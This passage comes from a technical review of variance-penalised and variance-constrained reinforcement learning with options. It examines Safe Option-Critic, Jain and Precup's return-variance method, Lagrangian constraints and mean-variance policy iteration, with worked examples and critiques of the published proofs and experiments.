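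The comparison with agents that use no options adds little evidence that the penalty helps. Safe Option-Critic outscores four such agents in Ms. Pacman and Amidar, but so does A2OC without the penalty. In Q\*Bert, the best of the four scores 21,308, well above every agent with options.

It is also unclear how many training runs the scores in the table come from. The preprint describes them as averages over 100 games, while the journal version describes the same scores as averages over five training runs of 100 games each. The scores fit the preprint's description better. Points come in steps of 10 in Ms. Pacman and 25 in Q\*Bert, so averages over 500 games could be any multiple of 0.02 or 0.05 respectively. All ten published averages for these games are multiples of 0.1 or 0.25, as averages over 100 games must be. Five runs probably exist, since the example commands in *safe a2oc delib*,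 the public code for these experiments, refer to a fifth run of Ms. Pacman at each weight. But they may have been used only for the learning curves, where the penalty helped slightly in Ms. Pacman and made no difference in Q\*Bert. If each score comes from one trained agent, a gap of 20 per cent could be due to a lucky run.

Jain and colleagues also watched the agents play. In a sample game of Ms. Pacman, the penalised agent ate all four power pellets, which make the ghosts flee, before it lost a life, whereas the plain agent had eaten only one when it lost its first life. In Amidar, where the player paints rectangles while avoiding enemies, the penalised agents painted more rectangles. They interpret this as a better understanding of the variability in the game's rewards. But a few sample games cannot show that the penalty caused the better play, since other factors could produce the same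 behaviour.

The starting position makes the paper's interpretation harder to accept. Every game of Ms. Pacman opens in the same maze with the same ghosts, so random starts cannot spread the penalty across the game as they do in four rooms. The opening move has a predictable reward, and a well-trained critic would make almost no TD error there. Yet changing $\psi$ from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts the mean score in Q\*Bert by nine-tenths. Penalising random variation in outcomes at the opening could hardly cause such a large drop. Errors in the critic and the repeated use of the stored penalty are more likely causes, and neither depends on how risky the game is.

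## Penalising the variance of the whole return

*Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance* (Jain and Precup, 2019) replaced the one-step penalty of Safe Option-Critic with a penalty on the variance of the whole return. This penalises noise wherever it occurs in the episode. On the short route in the earlier example, the penalty at the start rises from 0 to $207.6\,\psi$.

Write $z = (s,\omega)$ for a state-option pair, $Q(z,a)$ for the value that earlier formulas call $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$, and $W(z,a)$ for the variance of the return once the agent has taken action $a$ at $z$. Without the action, $Q(z)$ and $W(z)$ stand for the averages over the actions that the option might take. The agent maximises

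$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim\kappa}\bigl[\,Q(z_0) - \psi\, W(z_0)\,\bigr]$$

where $\kappa$ is again the distribution of starting pairs. Jain and Precup speak of constraining the variance, but the objective sets no limit on it and simply subtracts a fixed multiple.

### A recursion for the variance

To learn $W$ step by step, the agent needs an equation that links the variance now to the variance one step later. Take the TD error between one pair and action and the next:

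$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(Z_t,A_t)$$

The variance then satisfies

$$W(z,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\delta_t^2 + \gamma^2\, W(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1}) \;\big|\; Z_t=z,\,A_t=a\,\bigr]$$

This equation extends the earlier step-by-step form of the law of total variance to pairs and actions. It has the same form as the equation for an ordinary value function, with the squared TD error in place of the reward and $\gamma^2$ in place of the discount factor. An agent can therefore learn the variance with the same TD methods it uses for values.

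Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, proved the version for ordinary states, and the proof carries over to state-option pairs. It starts from the gap between the actual return and its expected value:

$$G_t - Q(Z_t,A_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\bigl[\,G_{t+1} - Q(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1})\,\bigr]$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives three terms. The first, the mean of $\delta_t^2$, is the one-step part of the recursion. The second is $\gamma^2$ times the mean square of the bracket, which is $W(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1})$ by definition. The third, the cross term, is $2\gamma$ times the mean of the product of $\delta_t$ and the bracket. Once the reward, the next pair and the next action are known, $\delta_t$ is a fixed number and the bracket averages zero, since $Q$ is the mean of the return from there, so the cross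 term is zero.

Jain and Precup print a different proof, and it fails at its last step. Their TD error contains the average value over all possible next pairs and actions, not the value of the pair and action that actually follow. What remains is the gap between $G_{t+1}$ and that average. The mean square of this gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[W(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1})\mid z,a\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(Q(Z_{t+1},A_{t+1})\mid z,a\bigr)$$

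but the proof keeps only the first term. The missing variance comes from not knowing where the next step will lead.

Suppose a move leads to a cell worth 40 or a cell worth 60 with equal probability, and nothing else is random. Without discounting, the variance of the return is 100. The sampled TD error is $+10$ or $-10$, so its square equals this variance. The averaged TD error and the variance at the next step are both 0, so a recursion that uses the averaged error gives a variance of 0. Safe Option-Critic's 2021 derivation also averages over the next state and therefore misses the effect of random transitions. In that paper, though, the mistake affects only the proof, because the stated recursion is correct when the TD error is sampled.

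### Direct and second-moment estimation

Most earlier methods estimated the variance indirectly, by learning the second moment $M = \mathbb{E}[G^2]$ alongside the mean and computing $\mathrm{Var}(G) = M - \mathbb{E}[G]^2$. This subtracts one large number from another. For the short route, $M$ is $45.68^2 + 207.6$, or about 2,294. If the agent overestimates the mean by 5 per cent, the estimated variance is $2{,}294 - 47.96^2$, or about $-6$, which would turn the penalty in a penalised objective into a bonus.

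Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct recursion with a second-moment method on the λ-return, a learning target that mixes observed rewards with the agent's value estimates. At λ = 1, the case Jain and Precup use, it is the ordinary return. The tests used a four-state chain with noisy rewards and a small continuing MDP with random transitions, usually with 30 runs per setting.

With equal step sizes, the two methods performed about equally well. When the value estimates were learned ten times as fast as the variance estimates, the second-moment method's variance estimate fell well below zero before recovering, while the direct method's approached the right answer smoothly. When the variance estimates were learned faster, both methods overshot, but the second-moment method overshot more. The second-moment method also gave noisier estimates when the value function was exactly right from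 the start, probably because its learning target is larger, since the mean square of a return is never smaller than its variance.

When the value function had errors, the second-moment estimates were closer to the truth on average but fluctuated much more than the direct estimates, which tended to be too high. The direct method had the smaller mean squared error overall. Sherstan and colleagues proved that if the squared value errors and a related covariance are at most $\epsilon$, the recursion is off by at most $3\epsilon$ at each step.

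These results favour the direct method for option-critic, whose critics often learn at different speeds. But Sherstan and colleagues ran their tests only with small tables of values and fixed policies. In option-critic, the policy changes while the agent estimates the variance of the return, so both critics are always somewhat out of date.

### Three penalised updates

In Safe Option-Critic, the penalty changes only the intra-option policies. Jain and Precup apply it to every part of the agent. For the intra-option policies, the update follows

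$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\omega(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,\bigl(Q(z,a) - \psi\,W(z,a)\bigr)$$

so an action gains probability if it leads to a high return on average and loses probability if the return after it varies a lot.

The policy over options, with parameters that can be called $\phi$, changes only when the previous option has stopped:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\Omega(\omega\mid s)}{\partial\phi}\,\bigl(Q(s,\omega) - \psi\,W(s,\omega)\bigr)$$

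This update lets the agent choose a low-variance option over a high-variance one, which Safe Option-Critic cannot do. At $\psi = 0.1$, the short-route option scores $45.68 - 20.76 = 24.92$, and the long-route option scores 44.77.

The termination update is

$$-\frac{\partial\beta_\omega(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,\bigl(A_Q(s',\omega) - \psi\,A_W(s',\omega)\bigr), \qquad A_W(s',\omega) = W(s',\omega) - W(s')$$

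Here $A_Q$ is option-critic's advantage $A_\Omega$, and $W(s')$ is the average variance over the options the agent might choose in $s'$. An option with above-average variance has a positive $A_W$, which makes it stop sooner. If the agent picks the two routes equally often, the short route's option has $A_Q = 0.45$ and $A_W = 103.8$. Option-critic would lengthen this option slightly, but with the penalty at $\psi = 0.1$, its net advantage is $0.45 - 0.1 \times 103.8 \approx -9.9$, so it becomes more likely to stop.

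The penalty probably also worsens option-critic's tendency to shorten its options. If the agent compares the running option with the highest available mean and the lowest available variance, then $A_Q \le 0$ and $A_W \ge 0$. The net advantage is therefore never positive, and the penalty lowers it whenever a less variable option exists. Jain and Precup don't report how long their options lasted.

### The algorithm and its two critics

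Jain and Precup's algorithm keeps one table for the values and another of the same size for the variances. The agent acts and switches options as in option-critic. After each action takes it to the next state $s'$, the agent learns as follows.

1. The value critic computes option-critic's usual TD error $\delta$, which includes the highest value among the options available if the current one stops.
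2. The variance critic computes an error of its own:

$$\bar\delta = \delta^2 + \gamma^2\Bigl\{\bigl(1-\beta_\omega(s')\bigr)W(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\min_{\omega'}W(s',\omega')\Bigr\} - W(s,\omega,a)$$

3. Each critic shifts its estimate for $(s,\omega,a)$ by a fraction of its error. The variance critic uses the smaller step size, so that the value estimates settle before it relies on them.
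4. The actor updates the intra-option policy and the termination function, using still smaller steps for the policy. If the agent has just chosen the current option, the actor also updates the policy over options.

The method learns during the episode, without waiting for the final return, so information about risk travels backwards one step at a time. On the short route, the agent therefore has to repeat the first five steps several times before the variance estimate at the start rises above zero.

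The two critics' targets can together describe an option that doesn't exist. Suppose an option always stops at the point where the agent chooses between the two routes. The value target uses the short route's mean, 45.68, because it is higher, while the variance target uses the long route's variance, 0, because it is lower. The earlier pair therefore appears to lead to a high return with no risk, and the agent underestimates how much return it must give up for safety. Using the mean and variance of the same option, chosen by the penalised score, would avoid this.

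The algorithm also misses randomness in the agent's own behaviour. Its TD error uses the value of the next state the agent reaches, without sampling the next action or whether the option stops. If the agent is equally likely to choose an action worth 40 or one worth 60, the value critic estimates 50 and the variance critic estimates 0. In a deterministic environment, the estimated variance would fall to zero once the values were right, however randomly the agent acted. The recursion does not have this flaw, because its TD error includes the next action.

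### Terms missing from the gradient

For the intra-option policies and termination functions, Jain and Precup write only that the gradient of the variance follows in the same way as option-critic's gradient of the value. But the variance recursion replaces the reward with the squared TD error, which, unlike the reward, contains values that change with the policy.

Write $c(z,a) = \mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2 \mid z,a]$ for the expected squared TD error. Differentiating the variance recursion and unrolling it gives

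$$\frac{\partial W(z_0)}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2k}\sum_{z}\Pr(Z_k=z\mid z_0)\sum_a\Bigl[\frac{\partial\pi_\omega(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,W(z,a) + \pi_\omega(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial c(z,a)}{\partial\theta}\Bigr]$$

The stated theorem has no derivative of $c$. It also uses a single average for both the mean and the variance, without separate discounts, although the proof for the policy over options contains the squared discount.

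Because of discounting, the agent should become less cautious as the episode goes on. An action at step $k$ should have weight $\gamma^k$ for the mean and $\gamma^{2k}$ for the variance, so the relative penalty weight is $\psi\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 82 per cent of $\psi$ after 20 steps and 37 per cent after 100. The algorithm uses the full $\psi$ at every step, so it is more cautious late in the episode than its objective requires. This might be welcome in practice, since late hazards are as real as early ones.

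The missing derivative can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the agent's only opening move leads to a cell worth 40 with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, it leads to another cell, where the option can choose a guaranteed 40 or a guaranteed 60. If the option always takes the 60, the mean return is 45 and the variance is 75. If it always takes the 40, the mean is 40 and the variance is 0. At $\psi = 0.2$, always taking the 60 scores 30 and always taking the 40 scores 40, so the objective favours the 40. Following the exact gradient also makes the option more likely to take the 40, whatever its current probabilities.

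The stated gradient moves towards the 60. Both actions in the second cell have certain outcomes, so $W$ is zero for each of them, and the opening cell offers no choice. Only the mean therefore guides the update, for any $\psi$. The variance comes from the difference between the two cells, and the stated gradient does not account for the fact that the option can remove this difference.

Another form of the exact gradient shows the missing incentive more clearly. For a later action, $D$ is the discounted rewards so far plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the value expected after the first action. The exact gradient penalises $D^2$ as well as the remaining variance, so it favours actions that bring the total back to what the agent expected at the start. This strengthens the incentive to recover after bad luck, but it also encourages the agent to throw reward away after good luck,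 as in the example. A designer might reasonably prefer the agent that takes the 60, but that agent is not maximising the stated objective.

The objective itself also leaves something out. The variance of the return from a starting pair, before the agent has chosen its first action, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid z_0) = W(z_0) + \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\omega}\bigl(Q(z_0,a)\bigr)$$

Jain and Precup penalise only $W(z_0)$, the average of the variances after each action. If the option begins with a coin toss between an action that always returns 40 and another that always returns 60, the penalty is 0 although the return variance is 100. The two become equal if the option learns to choose one action consistently.

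Jain and Precup also let the weight $\psi$ differ between state-option pairs. Their theorems use the current pair's weight, but their objective applies the starting pair's weight to the variance of the entire return. The theorems match the objective only if $\psi$ is constant, as it was in the experiments.

In the four-rooms environment, these omissions should matter little for a trained agent. Nearby cells differ in value by about half a point, so an accidental move in the wrong direction adds much less than 1 to the expected squared TD error, while a step on the ice adds 64 in the experiments below. The stated gradient includes this reward noise and propagates it back to earlier choices. The omissions are likely to cause larger errors in environments where random transitions determine whether an outcome is good or bad.

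### The double-sampling problem

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, had already published an exact variance gradient for episodes without options. For a known MDP, their formula includes the derivative of the one-step variance that the 2019 theorems omit. They also derived a version that an agent can estimate from complete episodes, with no TD errors at all. Let $L$ be the sum over the episode of the derivatives $\partial\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)/\partial\theta$. Then

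$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[G]}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}[G\,L], \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}[G^2 L] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\;\mathbb{E}[G\,L]$$

This is the likelihood-ratio method, which makes all the actions in a high-return episode more likely. It doesn't require differentiating the environment's probabilities, because they don't depend on $\theta$. The method would also work for options if $L$ included the log-probabilities of stopping and of choosing each option.

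The last term is hard to estimate because it is a product of two averages. If the agent estimates both from the same episode, it multiplies $G$ by $G\,L$, and the average of that product is $\mathbb{E}[G^2L]$, not $\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[G\,L]$. The whole estimate becomes $-G^2L$, which is biased, and collecting more episodes doesn't remove the bias. The agent can correct this by running two independent episodes under the same policy and taking $G$ from one and $G\,L$ from the other. The need for two independent samples is called the double-sampling problem. It is harder to solve for methods that need two independent next states from the same state and action, because outside a simulator the agent usually can't return to the same state and repeat the action.

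Tamar and colleagues avoid the second episode by keeping a running average $\tilde G$ of past returns. They estimate the variance gradient as $(G^2 - 2\tilde G\,G)L$ and update the policy much more slowly than the average, so that $\tilde G$ stays close to the current mean. (Their printed algorithm omits the factor $G$ from the second term, but their lemma requires it.) They prove convergence to a local optimum under standard conditions on the step sizes. A learned critic can serve the same purpose in the exact gradient for options. With a good estimate of the expected return, the agent can compute $D$ from one episode.

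Tamar and colleagues point out that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is computationally hard even when the MDP is fully known, so a local optimum is a realistic aim. In one of their examples, an agent makes two choices, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. It can get a mean return of $-2$, 0 or 2 with no variance, but it has to choose at random to get any other mean, which introduces variance.

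The test of the method used a simulated investor who could hold a safe asset or lock money into one that paid more interest but might default. Maximising the mean return produced a risky policy with higher gains, and limiting the variance to 20 produced a more cautious one. When the objective was the mean divided by the standard deviation, the investor almost never bought the risky asset.

Jain and Precup cite this work but object that such methods update only after a complete trajectory. That is a disadvantage in long tasks, and whole-episode gradients are also noisy. Jain and Precup's method is faster, but it follows a gradient with terms missing.

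### The 2019 experiments

In the main experiment, Jain and Precup again used four rooms with ice in one hallway, but the random rewards there had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 15. They trained 50 agents with $\psi = 0.1$ and 50 with $\psi = 0$. Both groups used the same learning rates: 0.15 for the value critic, 0.05 for the variance critic, 0.001 for the intra-option policies, 0.005 for the termination functions and 0.0005 for the policy over options. Different learning rates therefore cannot explain the results, although they might explain those of the Safe Option-Critic experiments.

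The penalty greatly reduced the spread of returns across training runs, and a sample trajectory shows the penalised agent going around the ice, as expected from the objective. A single step on the ice adds $0.1 \times 64 = 6.4$ points to the variance penalty. Since the goal has a discounted value of about 45 points, an agent should accept a detour of roughly 15 steps to avoid that step.

Jain and Precup also measured the return variance of trained agents. For 25 policies trained with different random seeds, they ran 100 rollouts from every starting cell, calculated the variance for each cell and averaged it over the policies. The resulting map shows lower variance for the penalised agents. Plain option-critic has high variance mainly in cells from which the route to the goal crosses the ice. These rollouts provide stronger evidence than the learning curves, because they measure how much the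 return varies under one fixed policy, which is what the penalty is meant to reduce. The map shows variance only as shades of colour, so the size of the reduction is hard to judge.

In *Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance*, one of two shorter accounts of the work, Jain used four options, random starting cells and a 0.2 probability that the agent would take an action other than the one it chose. Over 100 test trajectories, the penalised agent visited the frozen hallway less often. Jain adds that a risk-neutral agent should eventually match or exceed the mean return of a risk-averse one, and that any faster learning under the penalty comes from spending less time in noisy areas, which fits Gehring and Precup's explanation of their exploration bonus.

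In *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options*, Jain and Precup found a smaller spread at $\psi = 0.5$, again over 50 training runs. Their step sizes make this weight hard to compare with 0.1. The value critic had a step size of 1, so each update replaced its old estimate with the latest target. On the ice, each TD error is then the difference between two independent noisy rewards, and its square averages 128, twice the true variance. The variance critic had a step size of only 0.002, so after 100 visits its estimate had moved 18 per cent of the way to its target. For much of training, the agent therefore applied a large weight to a variance estimate that was far too small.

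For continuous control, Jain and Precup added the penalty to proximal policy option-critic (PPOC), which learns options for tasks with continuous actions such as motor forces. They tested it in the MuJoCo physics simulator on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid tries to get to its feet. Over 10 training runs in each task, the penalised agents' final scores varied less between runs. The shorter paper reports a similar result on Ant, a four-legged walker. Jain and Precup's slides, *Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance*, describe the scores as comparable to those of PPOC.

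These results are better evidence of how reliable training is than of how much the return varies. Ten runs can end with similar scores even if each trained agent behaves erratically from one episode to the next, and Jain and Precup report no variance over rollouts for these tasks. The simulated physics is deterministic, so episodes differ because of the agent's random actions and small changes in the starting position. The tabular algorithm ignores the randomness in the actions. The papers don't explain how the TD error was adapted for PPOC, so it is unclear whether the continuous version ignores it too.

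None of the 2019 papers compares the new penalty with the one in Safe Option-Critic. The variance of the return is a better measure of risk in principle, but their experiments show only that penalising it works better than having no penalty.

### The later actor-critic without options

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, develop the method further for agents that choose single actions. They repair the 2019 proof by proving the recursion with the sampled TD error. In their gradient and algorithm, they also discount the mean by $\gamma^k$ and the variance by $\gamma^{2k}$.

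The derivative of the squared TD error is still missing. A lemma in the appendix sets it to zero, but the proof replaces an average over next states and actions with the single pair that followed, which makes two derivatives cancel when they otherwise would not. The objective still averages over the first action, so it leaves out the spread between action values. Jain and colleagues claim that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite MDPs. In the example with outcomes of 40 and 60, however, it would move towards always taking the 60, which is not a local optimum at $\psi = 0.2$.

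The four-rooms evidence is stronger than in 2019. The agents with and without the penalty again used the same step sizes. Jain and colleagues estimated the return variance from 800 rollouts of each policy along the learning curve, averaged over 100 training runs. With a penalty weight of $\psi = 0.015$, the mean return was about the same as without a penalty, and the variance was clearly lower. Very large weights reduced exploration and lowered the mean return.

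In MuJoCo, they added the penalty to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They compared the result with plain PPO and with variance-adjusted actor-critic (VAAC), which learns the second moment and keeps track of the rewards so far. The table shows the mean and variance of the score over 100 rollouts, averaged over training runs. It also shows the relative spread, calculated here as the standard deviation divided by the mean, using those figures.

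| Task | Method | Mean | Variance (× 100,000) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,557 | 1.6 | 26% |
| HalfCheetah | VAAC | 1,525 | 0.8 | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | Variance penalty | 1,373 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Hopper | PPO | 1,944 | 6.6 | 42% |
| Hopper | VAAC | 1,991 | 6.5 | 40% |
| Hopper | Variance penalty | 1,624 | 4.0 | 39% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,058 | 12.1 | 36% |
| Walker2d | VAAC | 3,102 | 12.5 | 36% |
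| Walker2d | Variance penalty | 2,625 | 9.2 | 37% |

The penalty gave the lowest variance in every task but reduced the mean by 12 to 16 per cent compared with plain PPO. The agent became much more consistent relative to its score only in HalfCheetah. In Walker2d and Hopper, the results are hard to distinguish from those of an agent that simply scores lower. Multiplying every PPO score in Walker2d by 0.86 would give the same mean as the penalised agent and a slightly lower variance, and lower scores could also account for most of the variance reduction in Hopper.

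Jain and colleagues report that their direct method reached a lower variance in four rooms than a TD version of VAAC that they wrote themselves. In the pseudocode for that version, the update for the second moment never subtracts the current estimate, so the estimate would keep growing. If the code contained the same mistake, the result would be weak evidence about how direct and indirect estimation compare.

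An off-policy version learns about a target policy from data that another policy collected. To correct for this, it multiplies later returns by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. It then penalises the variance of these reweighted returns rather than the variance of the target policy's own return. If the target policy always takes the same one of two actions and the other policy picks between them at random, the ratio is either 2 or 0. The reweighted return then varies even where the target policy's own return is constant. Sherstan and colleagues give a separate recursion for each variance. In puddle world, the off-policy agents still learned to avoid the noisy puddle and had lower return variance than the alternatives. Their mean return was slightly lower at the larger penalty weight in the continuous version.

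## From a fixed penalty to a constraint

A penalty weight sets how much mean return the agent will give up for each unit reduction in variance, but it does not determine how much variance remains. In the earlier example with two routes, an agent with $\psi = 0.01$ takes the long route, which has a return variance of 0. If the long route took 40 steps instead of 12, its mean return would be 33.79, and the same agent would prefer the short route, with a variance of 207.6. A designer who needs the variance below some level therefore has to try several weights and measure the result of each.

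The alternative is to state the level and let the agent find the weight:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Var}(G) \le c$$

A cap of $c = 100$ on the variance limits the standard deviation to 10 points, whatever other routes the environment offers. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014) argue in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* that people usually find it easier to name the variance they can tolerate than the ideal trade-off between mean and variance.

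### Learning the penalty weight

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \psi\,\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(G) - c\bigr)$$

For a fixed $\psi$ this is the penalised objective plus a constant. The difference is that $\psi$, now a Lagrange multiplier, also changes during training. The policy moves to raise $L$ and the multiplier moves to lower it:

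$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G] - \psi\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\bigr), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \psi + \alpha_\psi\,(\mathrm{Var}(G) - c)\bigr)$$

The penalty grows while the variance is above the cap and shrinks while the variance is below it. The penalty can reach zero if the cap doesn't bind.

The step size $\alpha_\psi$ is much smaller than $\alpha_\theta$, so the multiplier changes on a slower timescale than the policy. This gives the policy time to adapt to the current multiplier, and each change in the multiplier depends on the variance of the adapted policy. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh add a third, still faster timescale for the critic. Tamar and colleagues keep the multiplier fixed.

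The policy update still requires the gradient of the variance. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh found that calculating this in the discounted setting requires the gradient of the value function at every state, so they estimate the variance gradient from simulations instead. They simulate the policy with and without a small random shift to all its parameters, then compare the results. This takes two simulations regardless of the number of parameters. In a simulated traffic-light task, where the cost was the number of vehicles in the system, their risk-averse controllers had a higher average cost than the risk-neutral ones but a lower variance.

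### Why the multiplier can keep cycling

Suppose the agent in the two-route example has a variance cap of 100. On the short route the variance exceeds the cap by 107.6, so with $\alpha_\psi = 0.00001$ each update raises the multiplier by about 0.0011. After five updates the multiplier passes 0.0044, and the long route becomes the better choice. That route has a variance of 0, so the multiplier falls by 0.0010 per update until the short route scores higher again.

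This cycle never ends. Over many updates the agent takes the short route about 48 per cent of the time, and the average variance is 100, as required. But whenever training stops, the final policy has a variance of either 207.6 or 0.

The best policy under the cap tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode and takes the short route with probability 0.48. Its mean return is 45.20. No fixed multiplier leads to this policy. If $p$ is the probability of the short route, the variance is

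$$207.6\,p + 0.83\,p(1-p)$$

where the second term comes from the difference between the two means. The curve bends downwards, so subtracting a multiple of it produces an objective that bends upwards, and the highest point is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. At the multiplier where the two routes tie, every coin toss between them scores slightly worse than either.

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that their algorithms converge to a local saddle point, a combination of policy and multiplier that neither update changes, and that the policy at that point satisfies the cap. The two-route example has no such saddle point.

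One simple remedy is to save the agent's policies during training and draw one at random for each episode, which gives a variance of about 100.2 here. Another is to make the penalty grow faster than the violation. Tamar and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared excess, $\max(0, \mathrm{Var}(G) - c)^2$. With a weight of 0.001 on that term, the agent in the example settles on a coin toss with a variance of about 102. This slightly exceeds the cap, but training produces one stable policy.

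### Replacing the variance with a reward

The double-sampling problem comes from the squared mean in $\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - (\mathbb{E}[X])^2$. A trick from convex analysis, called Fenchel duality, removes the square. For any number $y$,

$$2y\,\mathbb{E}[X] - y^2 = (\mathbb{E}[X])^2 - (\mathbb{E}[X] - y)^2$$

The left side is never larger than the squared mean, and equals it when $y = \mathbb{E}[X]$. The squared mean is therefore the maximum of the left side over $y$, and the penalised objective becomes

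$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \psi\,\mathrm{Var}(X) = \max_y\; \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[X - \psi X^2 + 2\psi y X\bigr] - \psi y^2\Bigr\}$$

Once $\psi$ and $y$ are fixed, only one ordinary average depends on the policy.

If $X$ is the reward of a single step, the agent can compute the expression inside the average at every step. The problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with a transformed reward:

$$\hat r = r - \psi r^2 + 2\psi y r = r - \psi(r-y)^2 + \psi y^2$$

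The second form shows that the agent loses points whenever a reward differs from $y$, the typical reward. If $X$ is the whole return, however, the trick doesn't produce a reward for each step as easily, because the square of a sum contains products of rewards from different steps.

### Per-step variance and return variance

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, proposed penalising the variance of single rewards instead. Draw a step at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for step $t$, and let $R$ be the reward on that step. Its mean is $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G]$, and its variance is the per-step variance. It limits the return variance:

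$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound holds because $(1-\gamma)G$ is a weighted average of the rewards in an episode. The squared distance of an average from any number is at most the average squared distance of the values being averaged, and taking the mean over episodes gives the bound.

Policies with the same return variance can still have very different per-step variances. Bisi and colleagues describe a deterministic environment with two policies, both with a return variance of 0. The rewards of one swing ten times as widely as those of the other, so its per-step variance is 100 times as large. They regard per-step variance's sensitivity to these swings as an advantage in finance, where a bank monitors its positions every day and large swings matter even if they cancel out by the end of the year.

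The per-step variance is much less suitable for an agent that has to reach a goal. The table gives both measures for the two-route example, including the zero rewards after the episode ends.

| Behaviour | Mean return | Return variance | Per-step variance | Bound on return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 45.68 | 207.6 | 24.8 | 248,000 |
| Long route | 44.77 | 0 | 22.2 | 222,000 |
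| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the per-step variance comes from the goal reward, because it is a single reward of 50 among zeros. The long route therefore has almost as high a per-step variance as the short one, even though it carries no risk. To guarantee a return variance of at most 100 through the bound, the agent would have to keep the per-step variance below 0.01, which it cannot do while regularly reaching the goal. With a penalty on the per-step variance, the long route scores best for weights between about 0.0035 and 0.02, and standing still scores best above that. With a penalty on the return variance instead, the long route beats standing still at any weight.

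Per-step variance makes more sense in tasks with steady rewards, such as running, where a reward far from the average usually means something has gone wrong.

### Mean-variance policy iteration

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use the transformed reward to turn any ordinary algorithm into a risk-averse one. Their method, MVPI, alternates between two steps:

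1. Set $y$ to the average reward of the current policy, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G]$.
2. Train the policy on $\hat r$ with that $y$.

Write $J(\pi,y)$ for the objective with $y$ fixed, and $J(\pi)$ for its maximum over $y$, which is the penalised objective. Neither step can make the policy worse:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_{k+1}, y_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k, y_{k+1}) = J(\pi_k)$$

MVPI keeps the weight $\psi$ fixed throughout, so it is still a penalty method. A designer could turn it into a constrained method by adding the multiplier update.

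An agent can get stuck despite the guarantee of steady improvement. Suppose it earns 1 on every step and could switch to a policy that earns 10 on every step. Neither policy has any variance, so the second is better. But at $\psi = 1$ and $y = 1$, the transformed reward is 2 for the first policy and $10 - 100 + 20 = -70$ for the second. The agent keeps the first policy because $y$ is based on its present rewards, so a much higher reward counts as a large deviation. In practice, Zhang and colleagues make only one small policy update before they adjust $y$, so an agent can escape if there are policies with rewards in between.

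For the main experiments, they combined MVPI with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control that learns from stored experience. They tested it on eight MuJoCo tasks, added random noise to every action, and trained 10 agents per task for a million steps. The table gives the change relative to plain TD3 over 100 test episodes at $\psi = 1$. The last column is the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a higher value means the agent's score varies less relative to its mean.

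| Task | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the agents by mean minus variance, and MVPI does better on this measure in six of the eight tasks. In these units the variance is often far larger than the mean, so the measure mostly ranks agents by variance. The last column is more informative, and it also improves in six tasks. In Hopper and Swimmer the agents became much more consistent with almost no loss of score, while in HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant their scores fell by about half.

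The improvement in Hopper and Walker2d is notable because when Jain and colleagues penalised return variance directly in 2021, the relative spread there hardly changed. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different base algorithms and only one added noise to the actions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods that limit or penalise the variance of the whole return, including those of Tamar and colleagues and of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh. Even after extensive tuning, these methods learned almost nothing, except for one in Reacher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that terms containing the squared return make the gradient too noisy for neural networks, and that estimating gradients by random shifts also works poorly with such networks. These results support using the per-step variance as a practical substitute for the return variance in tasks with steady rewards, although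 it bounds the return variance only loosely.

### VARAC

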